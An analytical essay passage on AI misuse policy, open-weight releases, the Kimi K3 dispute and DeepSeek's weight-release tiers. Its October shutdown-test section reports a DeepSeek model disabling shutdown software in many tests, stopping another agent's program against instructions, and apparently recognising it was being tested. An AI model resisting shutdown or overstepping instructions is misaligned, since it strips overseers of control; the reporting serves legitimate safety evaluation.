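2. A policy can aim at the frontier, wherever that is at the time, or at a fixed level of capability.
3. The ability to help a beginner hack a power grid or make smallpox is a fixed level. Rules against its spread have to cover more people and more computers every year.
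4. Such rules therefore become both more invasive and less effective.
5. Governments should instead use the interval to build defences.

Toner asks readers to imagine that the uranium needed for a small nuclear weapon kept shrinking. Inspectors could at first watch a few large facilities, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with a big enough plot of land, since soil contains traces of uranium. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) also compares AI with nuclear weapons. Nuclear nonproliferation took decades of diplomacy and even military confrontation, and it was at least somewhat enforceable because weapons depend on enriched uranium. AI has no equally lasting bottleneck at a fixed level of capability. Chips are a bottleneck at the frontier, which is why Toner thinks export controls are more realistic there.

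Many of the defences Toner proposes don't involve AI. Against hacking, she suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, putting new defensive tools into common software before attackers get the same abilities, and planning how the economy would recover from a major attack. Against biological threats, she suggests screening orders for synthetic DNA, developing vaccines that work against many viruses, stockpiling protective equipment and watching for outbreaks. She says she is not an expert in either field and offers these only as a sketch.

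*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already defined the general idea, which it calls adaptation, as reducing the expected harm from a given capability that has spread to a given extent. The paper recommends adaptation as a complement to controlling which systems companies develop and how those systems spread, because such control gets harder as the number of developers grows and also blocks beneficial uses.

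Toner wants more time for preparation. She supports keeping new frontier models private for a while, and she wants better forecasts so that preparation can start sooner. In 2025 she thought the time to prepare for biological misuse had already begun, because OpenAI had written that its models were close to helping beginners create known threats. The laboratory trial with mid-2025 models later found no clear benefit to beginners, so that warning was probably early. But an early warning does little harm if governments spend the time on vaccines and disease monitoring, which also help against natural outbreaks.

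Toner admits her plan could fail. AI might advance so fast that several new threats arrive at once, critical infrastructure might prove too hard to repair in time, or someone might find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking. DeepSeek's history makes the last possibility quite realistic. V3's weights were already public when R1 appeared, and the training that turned V3 into R1 cost about $294,000 in chip time. A similar discovery about hacking could upgrade every downloaded copy of a model, leaving defenders no time to prepare.

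### The argument for restricting release

For Toner, the clearest statement of the opposing view is a paper by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and entrepreneur Alexandr Wang. As she summarizes it, they want governments to track advanced chips, developers to build in safeguards against helping with attacks, and companies to lock down the weights of models that people could badly misuse, which would rule out releasing those models openly. They argue that if a single attack could kill millions of people, a defence that works most of the time is not good enough.

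In *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, Anderljung and Hazell expect that restricting access to some capabilities will become increasingly necessary as systems improve, though they accept that there are other ways to reduce misuse. Anderljung is also the senior author of the paper by Bernardi and colleagues, so one can support both restriction and adaptation. Toner has also found that many people who argue for nonproliferation, when pressed, want a delay of a year or two, which is close to her own position.

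What remains in dispute is what to do about a danger whose defence takes much longer than the interval. Suppose a defence against some biological threat needs five years. Six months of preparation would then be nearly useless, which supports restriction. But the restriction would have to hold for the full five years, and if training costs fall fourfold a year, a capability that first cost $100 million would by then cost

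$100 million / 4⁵ ≈ $98,000

A government would have to control everyone who could spend that much on chip time. Toner's argument is therefore persuasive over long periods. The case for restriction is strongest when a short delay would let defenders finish something specific. Neither approach would help much against a catastrophic danger that spreads quickly and takes a long time to defend against.

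### Why an open release is final

Once a company publishes a model's weights, it can no longer filter requests, ban users or withdraw the model. The only safeguards left are the model's trained refusals, which users can remove.

Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, from December 2025, gives the example of the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5. After its release, people discovered that it could produce sexual images of children. The model was eventually taken down, but copies still circulate. The article criticizes DeepSeek because its paper on V3.2 mentioned no safety tests before release. It describes V3.2 as probably not capable enough to be dangerous, but argues that developers have to find out when a model is that capable before they publish it.

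DeepSeek may have run tests without reporting them. Three months earlier, the South China Morning Post's *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for 'frontier risks', source says* had cited one unnamed source as saying that the company evaluated frontier risks internally. The article added that Chinese companies, unlike American ones, did not publish their findings. Unpublished tests could still have led DeepSeek to withhold a dangerous model, but they gave outsiders no warning to help them prepare for a model the company judged safe to release.

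Improvements to an open model don't replace the older copies either. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash on 9 September 2026 and updated the weights on 17 October. *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*, a guide to running the model with the vLLM software, recommends the October version but still lists the September one. Anyone who prefers how the September version behaves can keep using it.

A developer who waits can still publish next month, while one who publishes can't undo it. Waiting for a test is therefore worthwhile if

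chance that the test reveals a serious danger × harm avoided > benefit lost by waiting

If the chance is 2% and the harm would be 200 times the benefit of releasing a month earlier, the expected benefit of waiting that month is four times the benefit lost.

### The dispute over Kimi K3

Kimi K3, a more capable open model, made these arguments urgent in July 2026. Moonshot AI announced it on 16 July and at first offered it only as a service. Krywko (2026) reports in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* that demand soon exceeded the company's computing capacity, and within days it stopped taking new subscribers. On 27 July Moonshot published the weights, which let other companies run K3 on their own chips. Governments and security teams therefore had 11 days between first seeing the model and no longer being able to stop its spread.

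News Anyway's *China's Open-Source AI Strategy Splits Silicon Valley Over Kimi K3* (2026) describes the American reaction to K3, which had come third in a test of practical tasks from 44 occupations, behind one model each from Anthropic and OpenAI. Dean Ball, now OpenAI's head of strategy, had accepted the risk of R1's open weights in January 2025. He said he was surprised that the Chinese state still allowed companies to publish models this good, and wrote that the Trump administration's best move would be to "create large amounts of regulatory risk" around Chinese open-weight models. Agencies could, for instance, publish advice about possible hidden backdoors, and banks would then avoid the models without a formal ban. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, called this completely unacceptable and accused the leading closed companies of wanting the government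 to remove their competition. Ball later said that he had been making a prediction, not a recommendation, and that he supports open models until AI becomes too dangerous.

According to GZERO Media's *Open vs. closed* (2026), the White House was reportedly considering the harsher step of putting Chinese AI companies on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would cut off American access to them without a licence. It also accused Moonshot of distilling American models, which Moonshot denied. More than 20 companies signed a letter against restrictions, including Microsoft and Nvidia, which both profit when customers run open models on rented computers or newly bought chips. Semafor later reported that Washington was threatening sanctions and Beijing was promising to retaliate.

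The scheme that Ball described would have reduced lawful use and left misuse almost untouched, because it relied on federal guidance, which banks follow and ransomware gangs ignore. Sanctions might slow Moonshot's next model, but they can't recall K3. Catherine Thorbecke argues in *Panic over Moonshot’s Kimi K3 is a sputnik moment for ‘open’ AI* (2026) that an American ban would put American researchers at a disadvantage, since the rest of the world could still use the models. She also cites Hugging Face's use of a Chinese open model in its response to the July break-in as evidence that openness helps defenders.

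Her example supports a limited version of that claim. Defenders who can download a model don't need anyone's approval, can run it on machines that hold confidential data, and can keep using it if its developer changes its terms. But attackers get the same advantages on the same day, so defenders who still need months to prepare gain more from a delay.

Another worry in the American debate was that Chinese companies could collect users' data, but this has little to do with how much time there is to prepare. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told Semafor that safety depends on who owns and operates the server, and an American company can run a Chinese model on its own servers.

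K3 was probably not the emergency some officials feared. Semafor's *It's time to learn to live with open-source AI*, written a week after the announcement, found K3 far behind the best models at discovering security flaws. The article called a ban unenforceable and recommended preparing now for powerful models without safeguards. Toner made the same argument, and the government tests of K3 supported its premise that some time remained to prepare.

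Beijing's position was also more complicated than it seemed. The day after the announcement, Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, though The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026) notes that he also warned about the pace of AI in the same speech. A July commentary in the Indian newspaper DT Next said that the US views frontier models like nuclear weapons, while China views them like nuclear energy, a technology to share and sell. According to the commentary, K3's open release made it somewhat more likely that China sincerely considered the risks small. Z.ai's decision to hold back GLM-5.3 a month later suggests otherwise, as does the policy DeepSeek published in December.

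### The October shutdown test

Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is less hopeful that society can adapt to AI systems that escape human control, because society has no experience with that problem. In October 2026 a Chinese group published tests of a DeepSeek model that are relevant to the risk of losing control.

The group, Fangcun AI, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. It ran 34 evaluations of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash-1017, released on 17 October, and compared the results with those of earlier versions. The Hong Kong news service etnet reports that Fangcun designed five of the evaluations itself. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*, a Reuters story, reports that when the model was warned it was about to be shut down, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. When it was also explicitly told to allow the shutdown,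 it disabled the software in 2%. In another test, the model stopped a second AI agent's program to free memory, despite instructions not to interfere.

The drop from 39% to 2% suggests that the model was mostly carrying on with its task and had no settled aim of staying switched on. Fangcun's researchers similarly describe a drive to finish the job that can override caution. This is somewhat reassuring, but a company that runs 1,000 such agents with only a warning should expect about 390 of them to disable the software, and about 20 even with the instruction.

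The numbers are best treated as rough because the model often seemed to recognize that it was being tested, so it may behave differently in ordinary use. Fangcun also tested only between 4 and 25 October, which left at most nine days for the new version. It received no money or special access from DeepSeek, and it reported improvements over the earlier V4 models as well as problems. Its chief executive, Li Xiaojian, said in Global Times' *Chinese AI firm Fangcun urges greater attention to AI safety* that the results did not show a problem specific to DeepSeek.

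Fangcun's chief scientist, Dong Yinpeng, said that training alone can't keep models within bounds and that they also need outside monitoring while they run. The operator of a closed service can add such monitoring once for all its customers. Everyone who runs their own copy of an open model has to add it themselves, along with the instruction that brought the figure down to 2%. Li also repeated the argument that open weights allow more outside scrutiny, but Fangcun's tests didn't need open weights. Fangcun used DeepSeek's ordinary paid service, and a customer could have tested a closed company's model the same way.

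### DeepSeek's rules for publishing weights

In early December 2026 DeepSeek published a summary of its policy for managing systemic risks from AI. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it covers four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological threats, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets risk tiers for nearly the same four. DeepSeek's tiers depend on how a model compares with existing ones. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes them in *DeepSeek 发布开源 AI 风险管控文件* (2026):

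| Tier | Capability | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | None beyond the comparison itself |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the global frontier | Red-line analysis, strict measures to reduce risk, explicit approval and tests without safeguards; DeepSeek must also consider a staged release |
| L3 | At or above the global frontier | No release unless DeepSeek can show, in an internal record, a sufficient safety margin between the remaining risk and its red lines |

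A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek has decided not to cross. DeepSeek assigns a separate tier for each risk area, so a model could be L1 in biology and L3 in hacking. A company can't publish weights for one area and withhold them for another, so the strictest tier presumably determines whether DeepSeek can release the model's weights.

The tests without safeguards are an improvement because the policy has DeepSeek test a candidate for open release in roughly the form an attacker would run. A test of DeepSeek's own website, with its filters in place, would understate what the downloaded model can do for an attacker.

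DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash three months before the policy appeared. The company's paper on the model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), reports the best results of any open model on cybersecurity tasks. Under the new rules, the model would have been at least L2 for hacking and would have needed red-line analysis and approval. On one software engineering benchmark, it solved 74.2% of the tasks, compared with 74.0% for Anthropic's Opus 5 and 73.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The 0.2-point lead over Opus 5 is far too small to show which model is better. Software engineering isn't one of the four risk areas, so this result would not have made V4.1 Flash L3, but a similar result in hacking might have.

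### A rule that depends on the least cautious developer

Suppose the best model in the world scores 100 points on a test of hacking ability, and the best open model scores 70. Suppose also that a beginner could do serious harm with a model that scores 80 or more, and that DeepSeek has set its red line at 80.

| Situation | Best open model | Frontier | DeepSeek's new model | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
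| Ordinary release | 70 | 100 | 68 | L1 |
| Stronger model | 70 | 100 | 85 | L2 |
| The same model after a rival publishes one at 90 | 90 | 100 | 85 | L1 |
| Model ahead of the frontier | 90 | 100 | 105 | L3 |
| The same model after the frontier moves | 90 | 110 | 105 | L2 |

DeepSeek's 85-point model is above the red line. While the best open model has 70 points, the rules require an analysis that should block the release of DeepSeek's model. Once a less careful company publishes a model with 90 points, DeepSeek can publish the 85-point model without that analysis, although the model is just as dangerous as before.

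DeepSeek's release would often make little difference if attackers could already download a better model, but it could still add risk if DeepSeek's model were easier to run. If the rival's model needs 64 chips and DeepSeek's needs one, the weaker model gives the capability to many people who could not run the stronger one. A model with a lower average score can also score higher on one particular kind of attack. DeepSeek could fix most of this problem by requiring the red-line analysis at L1 whenever the best open model is close to a red line.

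The last two rows concern the preparation interval. At L3, DeepSeek can't publish a model that matches or exceeds the frontier unless it can show a safety margin, which guards against leaving defenders no time to prepare. But the policy, as reported, sets no minimum interval. If DeepSeek withholds the 105-point model until a competitor reaches 110, the model drops to L2, however little time defenders have had. L2 still requires the red-line analysis, so the result depends on how strictly DeepSeek carries out that analysis.

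TechNode and IT之家 don't say where the policy's red lines are, how large a margin is sufficient, which benchmarks decide a model's tier or who gives the approval. It is also unclear whether the "global frontier" includes models that American companies offer only to selected customers. If it does, fewer of DeepSeek's models will count as L3, and DeepSeek may have to rely on its competitors' published scores for the comparison.

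DeepSeek keeps the evidence of a safety margin in its own records, and neither account mentions an outside body that checks compliance. Chinese regulators may see those records, but neither account mentions this. Groups such as Fangcun can test a model after its release and publish any disagreement with DeepSeek's classification. By then people will have copied the weights, so it will be too late to correct a mistake about that model, though the published results can embarrass DeepSeek into being stricter with the next one.
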